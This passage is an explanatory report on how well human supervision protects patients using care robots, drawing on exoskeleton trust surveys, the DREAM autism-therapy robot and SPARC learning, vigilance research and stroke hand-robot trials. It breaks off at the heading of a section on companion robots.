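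The sample was unusual too. The researchers advertised in Facebook groups and were surprised to have enough responses within two days. Three-quarters of the respondents were fathers, two-thirds had a master's or other advanced degree, and three-quarters said their child had already used an exoskeleton. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not fully rule out repeat responses.

Later in 2017, the same team and a colleague surveyed 78 clinicians who treated children with movement disabilities. Only about a quarter of them worked with children who used exoskeletons, which makes the parents' 75% look even stranger. About 57% of the clinicians were somewhat or very concerned that a child might not use the device safely outside the clinic, and fewer than 8% trusted the child completely or almost completely. The clinicians seem far more cautious than the parents, but part of the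 gap may come from differences in how the questions were worded.

Experience with exoskeletons was also associated with more trust among parents, but not among clinicians. On a five-point scale, parents whose child had used one averaged 3.77, compared with 2.85 for other parents. The corresponding averages for clinicians were 2.50 and 2.33, which is not a significant difference. Perhaps the parents had learned what their child could do by watching her use the device. Or perhaps a few uneventful sessions, and the hope that the device would help, had made them complacent. We can't tell from the survey, because nobody checked how the children behaved in an exoskeleton.

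If parents do overtrust these devices, that is an argument for having somebody better informed nearby. At home, though, the supervisor would usually be the parent. When the researchers asked the clinicians how far they trusted parents to monitor a child in an exoskeleton, 10% trusted them completely, 40% trusted them somewhat, 31% had some concern, and 19% were concerned that the parent might not monitor the child. Making a parent the supervisor would not correct any mistaken beliefs the parent has about the device. The researchers suggest training that explains what the device can't do and perhaps lets families see it fail under controlled conditions.

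### A supervisor in name only

People can also trust a supervisor too much, and a nominal supervisor could leave a patient in more danger than having none. Suppose a clinic tells a mother that a therapist supervises her son's robot sessions remotely. She may reasonably leave the room to cook dinner. If the therapist only reads the session records on Fridays, nobody is watching the boy. Without the clinic's promise, his mother might have stayed with him.

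How often this happens with care robots is unknown, and the surveys above were not designed to measure it. Researchers could test it with a harmless robot by telling some families that a therapist was watching live and others that nobody was, then observing how closely the parents paid attention. The parents' survey gives some reason to expect a problem, because a significant share of respondents expected their child to supervise herself or would have supervised her remotely through text alerts. A text alert may bring a parent quickly, but not in time to stop a child from falling down the stairs.

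A supervisor in the room may also rely too heavily on the machine. Borenstein and colleagues cite research in which doctors who overtrusted automated cancer detection could miss some cancers. They also cite a review which found that incorrect advice from such systems sometimes led experts to reverse their own decisions. A therapist supervising a robot that has worked well for months could come to trust it just as much, and the patient would have no way of knowing.

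A patient who consents to treatment on the understanding that someone is supervising needs to know what that person will do. The clinic should tell her who will be watching, from where, and how quickly they could help. "A therapist will look at your results on Friday" will reassure fewer patients than "a therapist supervises every session", but it lets them decide whether they want somebody else in the room.

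## How does a therapist supervise a robot, and does watching catch errors?

Human operators chose every word and gesture for most of the robots that researchers have tried in autism therapy. In this method, which researchers call "Wizard of Oz", the child thinks the robot is responding to her, and the operator is often out of sight. Because the operator makes all the decisions, the robot makes no errors of judgement for anyone to catch.

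The method takes a lot of staff time. *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children* (Esteban, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) points out that a clinic needs an operator as well as a therapist. A remote-controlled robot also keeps no record of how the child performed, so staff have to work that out afterwards. *DREAM Lite* (Mazel and Matu, 2021) adds that the operator has to understand the therapy as well as the controls, so a clinic can't simply give the job to a technician.

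The researchers on DREAM, the European autism project, also rejected full autonomy. Esteban and colleagues thought it unrealistic, because a robot's choices would sometimes be wrong, and undesirable with vulnerable children. They chose supervised autonomy, in which the therapist sets the robot's goals and can override any action before the robot carries it out.

### One turn of a DREAM session

The child sits at a small table opposite the humanoid robot NAO. Three cameras and two Kinects, which sense depth as well as colour, record the session. The therapy covers imitation, taking turns, and joint attention, which means looking at the same thing as somebody else. Each exercise consists of many short rounds in which the robot gives an instruction, waits for the child to respond, and gives feedback.

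When the robot waves and says "Do like me!", the cameras follow the child's face and gaze, one Kinect tracks the position of her joints, and microphones pick up her voice. The software compares her movements with examples therapists have labelled, then estimates how likely it is that she is waving, doing something else, or doing nothing. It uses these estimates and the session so far to work out whether she is engaged and how well she is doing.

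The robot then looks up the next step in a script that therapists wrote. If she waved, the next step may be praise followed by another gesture. If she has lost interest, the software pauses the script and looks for a way to draw her back in. The proposed action appears on the supervisor's screen, and the supervisor can let it go ahead or choose another. The robot acts, and the next round begins.

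The software can misread a child before the robot proposes anything. In realistic conditions, the project's program for reading facial expressions was right only about 64% of the time, partly because children tend to show several emotions at once. A supervisor who looked only at the screen couldn't tell that the software had mistaken a frightened child for a surprised one. She has to watch the child as well, and form her own opinion before reading the robot's assessment.

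Esteban and colleagues also wanted the robot to alert the therapist whenever it could not interpret a situation reliably. The therapist would then not have to judge every step, but this only works if the software can detect when its interpretation is unreliable. If it misreads a child's face with high confidence, it will not alert the therapist.

In the full DREAM system, one person sat with the child and another supervised the robot. Mazel and Matu describe a simpler version, DREAM Lite, which one therapist runs from a tablet. To make it practical for schools, the developers removed the external cameras and sensors, which greatly reduced the robot's ability to make decisions. DREAM Lite therefore saved a member of staff by simplifying the equipment and returning more decisions to the therapist, which makes it closer than the full system to Wizard of Oz control, where a person operates the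 robot.

### How a robot learns from being corrected

The DREAM researchers hoped that supervisors would have less to do as the robot gained experience. Their method is called Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies (SPARC). At first, the supervisor chooses every action without suggestions, and the software stores each choice with the situation in which she made it. When a similar situation comes up, the software suggests what she did before. She can accept the suggestion, cancel it or pick another action, and the software learns from her response.

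If the therapist does nothing, the robot carries out the suggestion after a short delay. SPARC is meant to reduce her workload this way, because if nine suggestions in ten are good, she needs to act only on the tenth. But silence then counts as approval, and the record doesn't show whether she agreed with the robot or wasn't watching.

In *SPARC*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues first tested the method without children. Ten people from a robotics research group supervised a NAO robot as it helped a second NAO, which stood in for the child, sort pictures of happy and sad faces. The second robot looked away when its simulated engagement fell and complained if the first robot encouraged it too much. The supervised robot could prompt, praise, give feedback on a mistake, or wait. It displayed its suggestion with a three-second countdown, during which the supervisor could choose something else.

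Each person did one ten-minute session with a robot that learned from them and another with a robot whose suggestions were random. The five who began with the learning robot replaced 31% of its actions, then 68% of the random robot's. Those who began with the random robot replaced nearly equal shares, 50% of its actions and then 46% of the learning robot's. Once the researchers allowed for the supervisors' practice, the simulated child performed about equally well with either robot. So learning saved some work, at least compared with random suggestions, which are easy to improve on. The researchers expected SPARC to reduce how often the supervisor has to step in, but not how much attention supervision requires.

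*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) describes the first test with real children, at two primary schools in Plymouth, England. It involved tutoring, not autism therapy. The 75 children, aged eight to ten, played a touchscreen game about which animals eat what. NAO could encourage them, remind them of the rules, or move an animal closer to its food. For 25 children, a psychology student supervised the robot while it learned from her. For another 25, the robot worked without her, using what it had learned. For the rest, it explained the game and then gave no help.

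The researchers expected the student to intervene less as she worked through her 25 children, but the numbers of suggestions she accepted, suggestions she rejected and actions she chose herself all stayed roughly constant. She said that the work became easier, and the researchers noticed her typing notes on a laptop at the start of some sessions while keeping an eye on the controls. They took this as a sign that her workload had fallen, but it could equally mean that she was paying less attention.

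The unsupervised robot did about as well as the supervised one. Children in both groups discovered more of the links between animals and food than children with the passive robot, but scores on the knowledge tests rose by similar amounts in all three groups. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a robot choosing at random, or following rules written in advance, might have done no worse. For ethical reasons, the student and an experimenter stayed in the room throughout, out of the child's sight.

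*LEADOR* (2021) describes a later study in which a fitness instructor taught a robot to coach people through exercise. When the study added a cool-down phase, the instructor taught the robot to handle it before the robot worked on its own. The instructor also got to know each person's needs, and the robot kept treating people differently after the teaching ended. According to *LEADOR*, it behaved better than a robot following rules based on expert advice. In both projects, the human contributed most during a limited teaching period, so the case for supervising the robot afterward has to rest on catching errors.

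### Did the children benefit?

DREAM's clinical results show whether therapy with a human and a robot together can work, but they offer little evidence about the value of watching. In the project's first phase, the robot was still under remote control. Eleven children aged three to five each had several baseline sessions, then eight sessions with a human partner and eight with the robot, in random order. A second adult always helped the child interact with the partner. Esteban and colleagues report that the robot was at least as good as the human for taking turns, about equal for joint attention, and apparently worse for imitation.

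The project published its final trials in December 2025, more than six years after its funding ended. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials, one in a clinic and one in everyday settings.

| | Clinic trial | Everyday trial |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 69 | 63 |
| Mean age | 4.4 years | 5.9 years |
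| Equipment | Clinical set-up | Simpler set-up for schools or homes |
| Sessions | 12 | 5 |
| Result | Equivalent to conventional treatment, with higher engagement | Equivalent to standard treatment |

"Equivalent" is a stronger claim than "no significant difference", which a small trial can easily find by chance. MedPath, which reproduces the clinic trial's registration, describes it as an equivalence trial. In such a trial, researchers normally decide beforehand how big a difference would matter, then test whether the real difference is smaller. The registered plan was for eight 45-minute therapy sessions, but the published number is 12. That number may include assessments, or the plan may have changed.

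The everyday trial is harder to interpret. In the design Mazel and Matu described while it was under way, each child had three half-hour sessions with the robot, plus an assessment session before and after. The comparison group continued ordinary special schooling while waiting two weeks for the robot. If David and colleagues kept this design, "standard treatment" means ordinary schooling, and an equivalent result would suggest that an hour and a half with a robot added little to it, which wouldn't be surprising for so little therapy.

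According to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026), the researchers cautioned that no group of children went without therapy. Young children improve as they grow, so some of the progress in both groups may not have come from either treatment. *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity*, a 2026 review, counts these trials among the more rigorous in the field but recommends caution because they showed robot therapy to be equivalent to standard care, not better.

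Other trials leave more doubt. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled five trials of social and communication skills with 151 autistic children. The average effect favoured robots by a moderate 0.45 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, so the true average could be anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit.

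Both DREAM trials compared therapy with a robot to therapy or schooling without one. Neither included a group that used the same robot without anyone able to overrule it. Some families use autism robots at home without a therapist, but the DREAM trials don't show whether their children are worse off for it.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

The best evidence from DREAM's own researchers on whether supervisors catch errors comes from the first SPARC test, which included a robot that chose its actions at random. People who started with that robot replaced half of its actions and let the other half through. Many of the actions they let through were not mistakes, because more than one of the four options could be acceptable at once and waiting rarely did any harm. Still, the ten participants accepted a lot of random suggestions, even though they were robotics researchers in a quiet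 room with nothing else to do for ten minutes.

The student in Plymouth made the opposite mistake. In her third session she wrote that she was cancelling everything "in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions". Ten sessions later, she noted that the robot "was often suggesting good things but I was auto-skipping them". The robot made suggestions so often that she sometimes had no time to evaluate them properly. Rejecting everything is safe when the robot is only giving tips about a game, but it leaves the supervisor doing all the work, and she is no more judging each action than if she accepted everything.

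Research on how long people can keep watching comes mainly from aviation and the military. The psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to understand why radar operators missed faint signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he gave people a deliberately dull task. For two hours they watched a pointer move in steps around a blank clock face, and they had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. A therapy session is more interesting and often shorter than an hour, but a therapist may supervise several in a day. As the robot improves and makes fewer errors, her task also becomes more like the one Mackworth tested.

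In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people notice an automatic system's failures while doing other work. Volunteers carried out several tasks in a simplified flight simulator while the system looked for engine faults, and they were supposed to notice when it failed. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had a constant level of reliability caught far fewer failures than people whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring the engine was their only task, people were good at catching failures with both kinds of system.

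A therapist running DREAM Lite leads the session, watches the child and operates the tablet at the same time. The flight experiment suggests that someone whose only task was to watch the robot would miss fewer of its errors, which is a reasonable argument for a separate supervisor. However, this would bring back the second member of staff whom DREAM Lite was designed to do without, and that person's attention might lapse, as it did for people watching Mackworth's clock.

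Over-reliance can also affect people who are alert. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. The aid was usually right. When it failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event more often than students who used only the instruments. Many also followed the aid when it was wrong, even though the instruments contradicted it. A therapist can check the screen against the child, as the students could check the aid against the instruments. But if the screen shows that the child is engaged, the therapist may not look closely enough to notice that the child is about to cry.

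None of these experiments involved care robots or therapists with years of practice at reading patients. The results give good reason to expect that therapists will miss some errors, but they can't be used to estimate how many. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by having a harmless robot occasionally propose a wrong action and counting how often therapists stop it at the start and end of the day.

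Ben Green studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used in government decisions. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, such as judging when to override a computer's advice. He thinks the policies make matters worse by giving a false sense of security, making it easier for governments to adopt flawed software, and letting officials and vendors blame whoever was supposed to oversee it. Green would require an agency to justify using the software at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

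Green writes about judgments such as how risky a defendant is. A judge cannot check a risk score against what the defendant will later do, but a therapist can see whether a child waved and, within seconds, how the child takes the robot's response. The therapist's corrections should therefore be better informed than the judge's. But Green's demand for evidence applies equally to care robots. A clinic that relies on a therapist to catch a robot's errors ought to know how many the therapist catches, and DREAM's trials were not designed to measure this.

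### An arm that presses too hard

Even a perfectly attentive supervisor may be too slow when a robot can use force. Suppose a robot arm is guiding a patient's forearm when a fault makes it press the forearm against the armrest. If the robot moves at 20 millimetres a second and each further millimetre adds 10 newtons of force, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar, the force rises by 200 newtons every second. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy, and real robot arms and patients vary widely.

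Engineers can program the arm to stop when the force reaches a limit, say 30 newtons. Some research arms check their sensors a thousand times a second, so most of the delay in stopping comes from the motors and brakes. If detection and stopping take a twentieth of a second in total, the force rises by another 10 newtons and peaks at 40.

A human supervisor has to notice the problem, decide to act and press a button before the motors begin to stop. Woods and colleagues, in *Factors Influencing the Latency of Simple Reaction Time* (2015), tested 1,469 people who were waiting for a signal with a button under their finger. They pressed it in 0.21 seconds on average, after the researchers subtracted delays in the equipment. People who aren't expecting a signal take much longer. In *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), Marc Green reviewed research on drivers and estimated that they need about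 1.5 seconds to brake for a surprise, such as something moving into their path. This includes moving a foot to the pedal, which is roughly comparable to moving a hand to a stop button.

The table below shows the peak forces if the supervisor notices the fault when the force reaches 30 newtons and the motors take the same twentieth of a second to stop. The last column repeats the calculation for an arm moving at a tenth of the speed.

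| What stops the arm | Total delay | Peak force at 20 mm per second | Peak force at 2 mm per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit | 0.05 s | 40 N | 31 N |
| Supervisor with a finger on the button | 0.26 s | 82 N | 35 N |
| Surprised supervisor | 1.55 s | 340 N | 61 N |

At the higher speed, the surprised supervisor stops the arm only once it is pressing with a force equal to the weight of about 35 kilograms. Even this comparison favors the supervisor, because nobody can see a force of 30 newtons. She would probably notice it when the patient winced or cried out, but a stroke patient who has lost feeling in the arm might do neither.

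Slowing the arm helps far more than making the supervisor more attentive. A surprised supervisor stops the arm at a lower force when it moves at 2 millimetres a second than a fully prepared one does at the higher speed. So a designer who wants human supervision to protect patients from a strong machine has to make the machine slow enough for a human to keep up with, or limit how hard it can push.

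Automatic limits have weaknesses too. A sensor can fail, and a limit that is safe for most people may be too high for someone with brittle bones or a sore shoulder. The software also can't account for a fall the patient had last night unless somebody enters it. A therapist can lower the limit before the session and check the arm for marks afterwards. Neither task requires fast reactions, but she does need to know the patient.

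### Errors that leave time to act

SPARC's three-second countdown falls between these extremes. It is long enough for an alert supervisor to press a button, but it may not be long enough to decide whether a child needs praise or a rest. The wrong choice rarely matters much. If the robot says "well done" to a child who made a mistake, the therapist can correct it in the next round.

Other errors build up over several minutes. For example, a child in an imitation exercise might be unable to copy the robot's gestures. The robot follows its script, repeats the instruction and tells her she got it wrong. After the third or fourth attempt she turns away, and a few rounds later she is crying. A therapist who looks up once a minute could still step in before the crying starts, by choosing an easier gesture, taking over from the robot or ending the session.

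Software could catch part of this. A program can reliably count failed attempts and make the exercise easier after three. It is worse at telling whether a child has turned away because she is upset, tired, or distracted by somebody walking past the window. Esteban and colleagues were concerned about robots that carry on when a child refuses to take part. A person who knows the child will often recognise a refusal that the software has not learned to detect.

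An unsuitable exercise can take even longer to notice. If a programme is slightly too hard for a patient, each session may look acceptable, and only the results over two weeks will show that she has stopped improving. A therapist reading the records might spot this sooner than one who sat through every session, because the trend is easier to see on a chart. The DREAM system was designed to record a child's performance automatically, which Esteban and colleagues hoped would free therapists to oversee different children and plan each one's treatment.

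For errors like these, the therapist has to look often enough to notice a change before it does harm. If a child becomes distressed within a minute, the therapist may have to stay in the room and watch closely. A therapist within earshot has plenty of time to respond to an adult who can say that an exercise is too hard.

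## What happens to stroke therapy when the therapist leaves the room?

A stroke can leave a person with a hand that barely opens, and the main treatment is practice. The patient repeatedly tries to grasp, turn or release things, and with enough attempts the surviving parts of the brain can relearn some of the lost control. A therapist usually guides this work one-to-one, so every extra hour of practice takes another hour of the therapist's time. If patients could practise safely on a robot by themselves, they might practise much more.

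### How much practice patients get

Therapy dose is the amount of therapy a patient receives, counted in minutes, sessions or repetitions. Devittori and colleagues cite programmes that gave people 25 to 30 hours of therapy a week and helped them even long after their stroke. Ordinary care offers far less. Shankar, Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *Telerehabilitation robotics for upper limb rehabilitation after stroke (TRUST)* that patients in Singapore typically have three hours of therapy a day in a rehabilitation hospital. After discharge, they wait two to six weeks for their first outpatient appointment, and some then go only once a month.

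After the therapist leaves, a stroke patient who keeps failing to pick up a cup with the weak hand soon uses the other one. The weak hand then gets less practice and becomes weaker, which gives the patient more reason to avoid it. Stroke researchers call this learned non-use, and it can do lasting damage.

More therapists would not solve the whole problem. *Technology-Assisted Rehabilitation Gym for at-home Training (TARGeT) for stroke survivors* (Kager, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites Singaporean figures in which adherence to rehabilitation falls to 20% three months after a stroke, 10% after six months and 4% after a year. The main reasons were the journey, the cost, and not wanting to burden carers. A robot at home removes at least the journey.

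More practice does not always bring more recovery. In *Poststroke Neurorehabilitation Using a Soft Robotic Glove Combined With a Virtual Environment*, Proulx, Higgins and colleagues (2025) randomised 11 inpatients in Montreal to ordinary therapy, either alone or with ten half-hour sessions using a robotic glove. An occupational therapist supervised every session. The five people who finished the glove programme made a median of 2,543 extra hand movements. Their median gain on the Action Research Arm Test, which scores how well a person handles objects on a scale up to 57, was 4 points, against 4.5 for the four people who finished in the other group. On the Fugl-Meyer scale, which scores the movement and sensation of the arm out of 66, the gains were 5 points with the glove and 4 without it. A trial with nine finishers could easily miss a real benefit, but these results are a reason not to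 assume that more repetitions lead to more recovery.

### Thirteen patients in Brissago

The Swiss trial of the ReHapticKnob hand robot involved 13 inpatients aged 49 to 77 at a rehabilitation clinic in Brissago. Their strokes had occurred an average of two weeks earlier. Recruitment began in November 2020, and all 13 had finished by April 2023.

Devittori, Ranzani and colleagues (2023) set out the procedure in advance in *Progressive Transition From Supervised to Unsupervised Robot-Assisted Therapy After Stroke*. The week of teaching and the week with the therapist in the background had five sessions each. A readiness checklist then assessed whether patients could do each assigned exercise correctly, reach the robot or sit properly in front of it once an escort had brought them, and get through a session without calling for help. Patients who didn't pass had another minimally supervised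 week before trying again. Those who passed had two weeks alone with the robot.

By then the robot was doing much of what the therapist had done in the first week. The patient logged in with a fingerprint, and the software chose the exercises, adjusted their difficulty, and gave feedback. An emergency call system stood next to the device. The clinic printed a 45-minute slot on each patient's weekday timetable, but told patients that attendance was optional.

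Twelve of the 13 participants went on to train alone, one of them after an extra week. Those who completed both unsupervised weeks averaged 360 minutes on the robot, on top of their usual therapy. The least active did 197 minutes and the most active 609. No adverse events occurred, and the robot did not malfunction.

Patients trained on about 77% of the available days and 89% of weekdays, which means they came on only about half of the weekend days. At weekends the clinic printed no timetable and had fewer staff to escort people in wheelchairs. On weekdays, printed appointments may have partly replaced a waiting therapist in getting patients to attend.

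The researchers also checked whether people simply switched the robot on and sat there.

| | Therapist teaching | Therapist in background | Patient alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions per minute | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Correct answers | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| Share of session spent exercising | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Patient's rating of the session, out of 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

Patients evidently kept working when the therapist left, and they didn't become careless. They sped up after the first week, probably because they needed fewer explanations. But everyone went through the phases in the same order, so improvement from two weeks of practice could have hidden some harm from the therapist's absence.

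The average usability score rose from 80 to 85 out of 100 after the unsupervised weeks, and the satisfaction score fell from 82% to 80%. Neither these changes nor the drop in session ratings was statistically significant, but with only a dozen people, the researchers could have missed a real decline. Some patients were also unhappy despite the high averages. Nobody had scored the robot's usability below 55 before training alone, but someone gave it 35 afterwards.

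One man never passed the checklist. He often pressed too hard on the handles, so the robot locked them, as it was designed to, and he couldn't continue until someone came to help. After three minimally supervised weeks, he still couldn't finish his sessions without help. His cognitive score was the lowest in the group and the minimum for entry to the trial, which may or may not explain his difficulty.

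Someone in the next room could have unlocked the handles for him, although frequent lockouts would soon have tried everybody's patience.

The patient who needed an extra week had difficulty fastening the Velcro straps because the arm that was not in training was also weak. More severe disability did not necessarily stop people from training alone. Three of the four patients who were in wheelchairs and depended on escorts reached the unsupervised phase.

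Devittori and colleagues also report that older patients and those with milder impairments trained for less time. Choosing patients on that basis would be a mistake, because the analysis tested six possible influences on training time in at most 11 people.

### Eight patients who took the robot home

*Feasibility of post-stroke hand rehabilitation supported by a soft robotic hand orthosis* (Tanczak, Plunkett and colleagues, 2025) tested a different device with eight people in Singapore. On average, they were 51 years old and had had a stroke 17 months earlier. The device, developed by researchers in Zurich, straps onto the hand and weighs 270 grams, with the battery in a small backpack. When the wearer presses a button, flexible springs close or open the fingers.

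Over three weeks, occupational therapists led nine sessions in which the patients gripped and moved bottles, ping-pong balls and other everyday objects. After a week's break, each patient took the device home for two weeks, along with the same objects and a list of tasks to try. The researchers suggested at least ten one-hour sessions but did not press anyone who did less.

| Average per patient | Clinic, 3 weeks | Home, 2 weeks |
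|---|---|---|
| Minutes of active use | 521 | 486 |
| Grasps | 809 | 1,293 |
| Grasps per hour | 98.2 | 150.8 |
| Gain on the Action Research Arm Test | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Gain on the Fugl-Meyer scale | 4.9 | 1.1 |

Six of the eight patients worked faster at home. The difference in hourly rate had a p-value of 0.08, meaning that if the setting made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time. That is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold.

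The patients made good use of the freedom. More than a third of the home sessions took place after six in the evening, and about a quarter at weekends, when many clinics are closed. The patients practised for 81% of the suggested ten hours. Tanczak and colleagues raise this to 108% by adding an assumed 15 minutes per session for setting up and packing away, but 81% is the better figure because that extra time isn't spent practising.

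These patients still had some human help. To join the study, each needed a carer or relative who could help with training at home. At least four needed some help straightening their fingers to put the device on. How much else the carers did is unknown because few patients filled in their home logs properly. The device's plastic fingers sometimes snapped until the engineers found a tougher material, and staff made up to five visits to a single home.

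Nobody reported pain or an adverse event. But staff asked about these during and at the end of clinic sessions, so they would have learned of a problem between sessions only if the patient remembered to mention it.

### Are more grasps better practice?

In the clinic, the therapists watched how patients moved and discouraged compensation, which means using a healthier part of the body to make up for a weak one. For example, a patient reaching for a bottle might lean forward from the waist instead of straightening the elbow, so the elbow gets no exercise. At home nobody corrected this, and Tanczak and colleagues list less emphasis on perfect form among the possible reasons for the faster pace.

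The way the researchers counted grasps makes the comparison even harder. The backpack recorded every command to open or close, so the count included both careful grips on a bottle and idle presses of the button. The researchers removed breaks of more than five minutes from the training time but kept shorter ones. A therapist who spent two minutes explaining a better grip would therefore have lowered the patient's number of grasps per hour, even if the explanation was the most useful part of the session.

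How hard the patient tries also matters. *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* (2026) reviewed 13 controlled studies with 369 people. Both the experimental and comparison groups generally improved, and in most studies neither group did clearly better. In one of the exceptions, patients did better when the robot helped only as much as they needed than when it helped constantly. With a device that closes the hand at the press of a button, how hard to try is largely up to the wearer. Without a therapist there to say "now try to squeeze with it", a patient may let the springs do the work.

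The test scores don't show whether practice at home was worse than practice in the clinic. Most of the improvement on the Fugl-Meyer scale came during the clinic phase, and most of the improvement in handling objects came at home. This is only weak evidence that therapists restore movement and patients then learn to use it in daily life, because three of the eight people made nearly all of the home gain on the Action Research Arm Test, and the effects of the clinic sessions may have taken time to appear. The assessors were also members of the therapy team, knew what training the patients had received, and had treated some of them before.

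Patients in the Swiss trial gained 9.67 points on the Fugl-Meyer scale, 43% more than the 6.75 points gained in an earlier trial of the same robot at the same clinic. In the earlier trial, robot sessions replaced some conventional therapy, whereas here they were added to it. Devittori and colleagues take the difference as support for the idea that a higher dose of therapy helps.

It is weak support, because people were not randomly assigned to the two trials. The groups were similar in age and initial impairment but may have differed in other ways. People also often recover quickly in the first weeks after a stroke, regardless of treatment. The team had said in its protocol that, without a control group, nobody could tell how much of the recovery was due to the robot.

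Even if the extra dose helped, much of it was supervised. Before the therapist left, each patient had at least ten additional sessions with a therapist in the room, or at least 450 minutes if each session lasted the planned 45. The unsupervised weeks added 360 minutes. The 43% therefore can't be attributed solely to training without a therapist.

At least one small controlled study has tested reduced supervision. In the study, described by Kager and colleagues, ten patients used six devices in turn, with one therapist for every six people. They improved about as much as ten others who had the same amount of conventional one-to-one therapy. However, the groups differed in both equipment and supervision, so the devices may have made up for the reduced supervision, or one-to-one supervision may not have been needed.

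### Who was left out, and what could still go wrong

The home and clinic studies provide little evidence about patients with marked cognitive problems. The Swiss team excluded people with moderate to severe cognitive deficits, and Tanczak and colleagues required a score of at least 22 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory, attention and reasoning.

The Montreal trial of the robotic glove was less strict, and it suggests that a cutoff score is a crude guide. An 84-year-old who scored 18 withdrew, overwhelmed by the technology, while a 56-year-old who scored 15 completed the programme with a therapist beside her. Nobody knows how she would have managed alone. A checklist of what each patient can do with the robot could have been fairer to both than a test score, provided somebody repeated it if their condition changed.

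The safety record is encouraging but limited. In the Swiss and Singaporean studies, a total of 20 people trained without a therapist for at most two weeks, with no recorded harm. Even if each person had a 14% chance of injury over that time, a group of 20 would have no injuries about 5% of the time. So the results rule out very frequent injuries but not uncommon ones. The general reviews of adverse events give better reason to expect few serious injuries from hand devices, though most of that evidence comes from supervised use.

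### Keeping it up at home

Researchers have been sending robots home with stroke patients for more than a decade. In *Home-based Computer Assisted Arm Rehabilitation (hCAAR) robotic device for upper limb exercise*, Sivan, Gallagher and colleagues (2014) recruited 19 people to play computer games using a powered joystick that assisted their weak arm. In *Feasibility study into self-administered training at home* (2015), patients used an arm and hand device for 105 minutes a week without direct supervision. Stroke patients in India trained much more, about 64 minutes a day for four weeks, on a hand robot called PLUTO. *The facilitators and barriers to home-based robotic rehabilitation in India* reports that carers helped them, and recommends a controlled trial.

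*Home-Based Therapy After Stroke Using the Hand Spring Operated Movement Enhancer* (2021) describes a trial in which 15 people used a spring-powered hand device with no motor at home. Five withdrew, for reasons including pain when using the device, failure to keep up with the training, and unrelated medical problems. The ten who finished could all put it on without a carer, but engineers still visited every week to repair and adjust it. Judging the device only by the people who finished would make it look easier to live with than it was.

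Patients may also practise less when nobody is expecting them. Heremans, Alves Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of ROBUST*, asked ten people in Belgium to do six hours a week of robotic and therapist-led training at a laboratory and another six hours of exercises alone at home, without a robot. Nine completed the four weeks. Adherence was 100% for the laboratory sessions and 67% for the home programme, even though the researchers discussed goals and obstacles with the patients every week. The home exercises differed from the laboratory ones, so the therapist's absence may not explain the whole gap.

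It is hard to say how typical this is. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation* found that only four of its 38 studies reported adherence itself, and they defined it differently. Most reported attendance or dropout instead. A patient who leaves the device in a cupboard but never formally withdraws would not count as a dropout.

People other than therapists can provide encouragement. *Perseverance with technology-facilitated home-based upper limb practice after stroke* quotes a woman who set up her training system at the office, where she had "a lot of cheerleaders". The same review includes a warning that two hours of robot therapy a day may be too much of a burden, particularly on top of other exercises.

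A home robot should also be compared with cheaper ways of practising alone. *Effect of Home-Based Virtual Reality Training on Upper Extremity Recovery*, a 2025 review, includes two trials (of 11 and 19 people) that compared a virtual reality exercise system with a graded programme of ordinary arm exercises. Neither found a significant difference. Virtual reality can't move a paralysed hand, so a robot may still help people too weak for ordinary exercises. A booklet and a box of household objects might work nearly as well as a robot for people who can already grip a cup.

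Two larger studies in Singapore should give better data on dropouts and safety. Both use H-Man, a tabletop robot that guides the arm through reaching movements. Shankar and colleagues began recruiting for TRUST in October 2024 and plan to enrol 54 people at three hospitals. Patients start with 30 minutes a day at home and can build up to two hours from the seventh day, as long as pain and fatigue stay within set limits. A carer supervises as needed, and a therapist spends 15 minutes a week reviewing each patient's data.

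TARGeT, the study by Kager and colleagues, aims to give up to 30 people six weeks of daily training with an armband that senses muscle activity and H-Man, a portable successor to the ReHapticKnob. Its therapists check the records at least once a week and contact any patient who has not trained for two days in a row. The researchers call the training unsupervised, but every participant must have a carer available to help. Data collection was due to end in June 2026, and the protocol, published that September, contains no results.

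Both studies again exclude people who score 21 or below on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, and neither has a randomised control group. Kager and colleagues will compare their patients with people from earlier studies, a comparison with the same weakness as the Swiss 43%. Shankar and colleagues argue that withholding a potentially useful robot from a control group would be ethically questionable. A trial of supervision could avoid this problem by giving every patient the same robot for the same number of hours and randomising only whether a therapist stays in the room.

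## Do companion and therapy robots work without a human facilitator?

A hand robot gives stroke patients a task, and most of the patients in Brissago continued with it after the therapist left. A companion robot lies in someone's lap and responds to stroking but sets no task, and a person with dementia may not know what it is or what to do with it. Many care homes and research teams therefore have a facilitator start the interaction. Researchers, nursing staff or relatives did this in 27 of the 69 studies that Trainum and colleagues reviewed.

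If companion robots work only with a facilitator, somebody has to attend every session, even though these robots are unlikely to hurt anyone.

### Paro and the person who brings it

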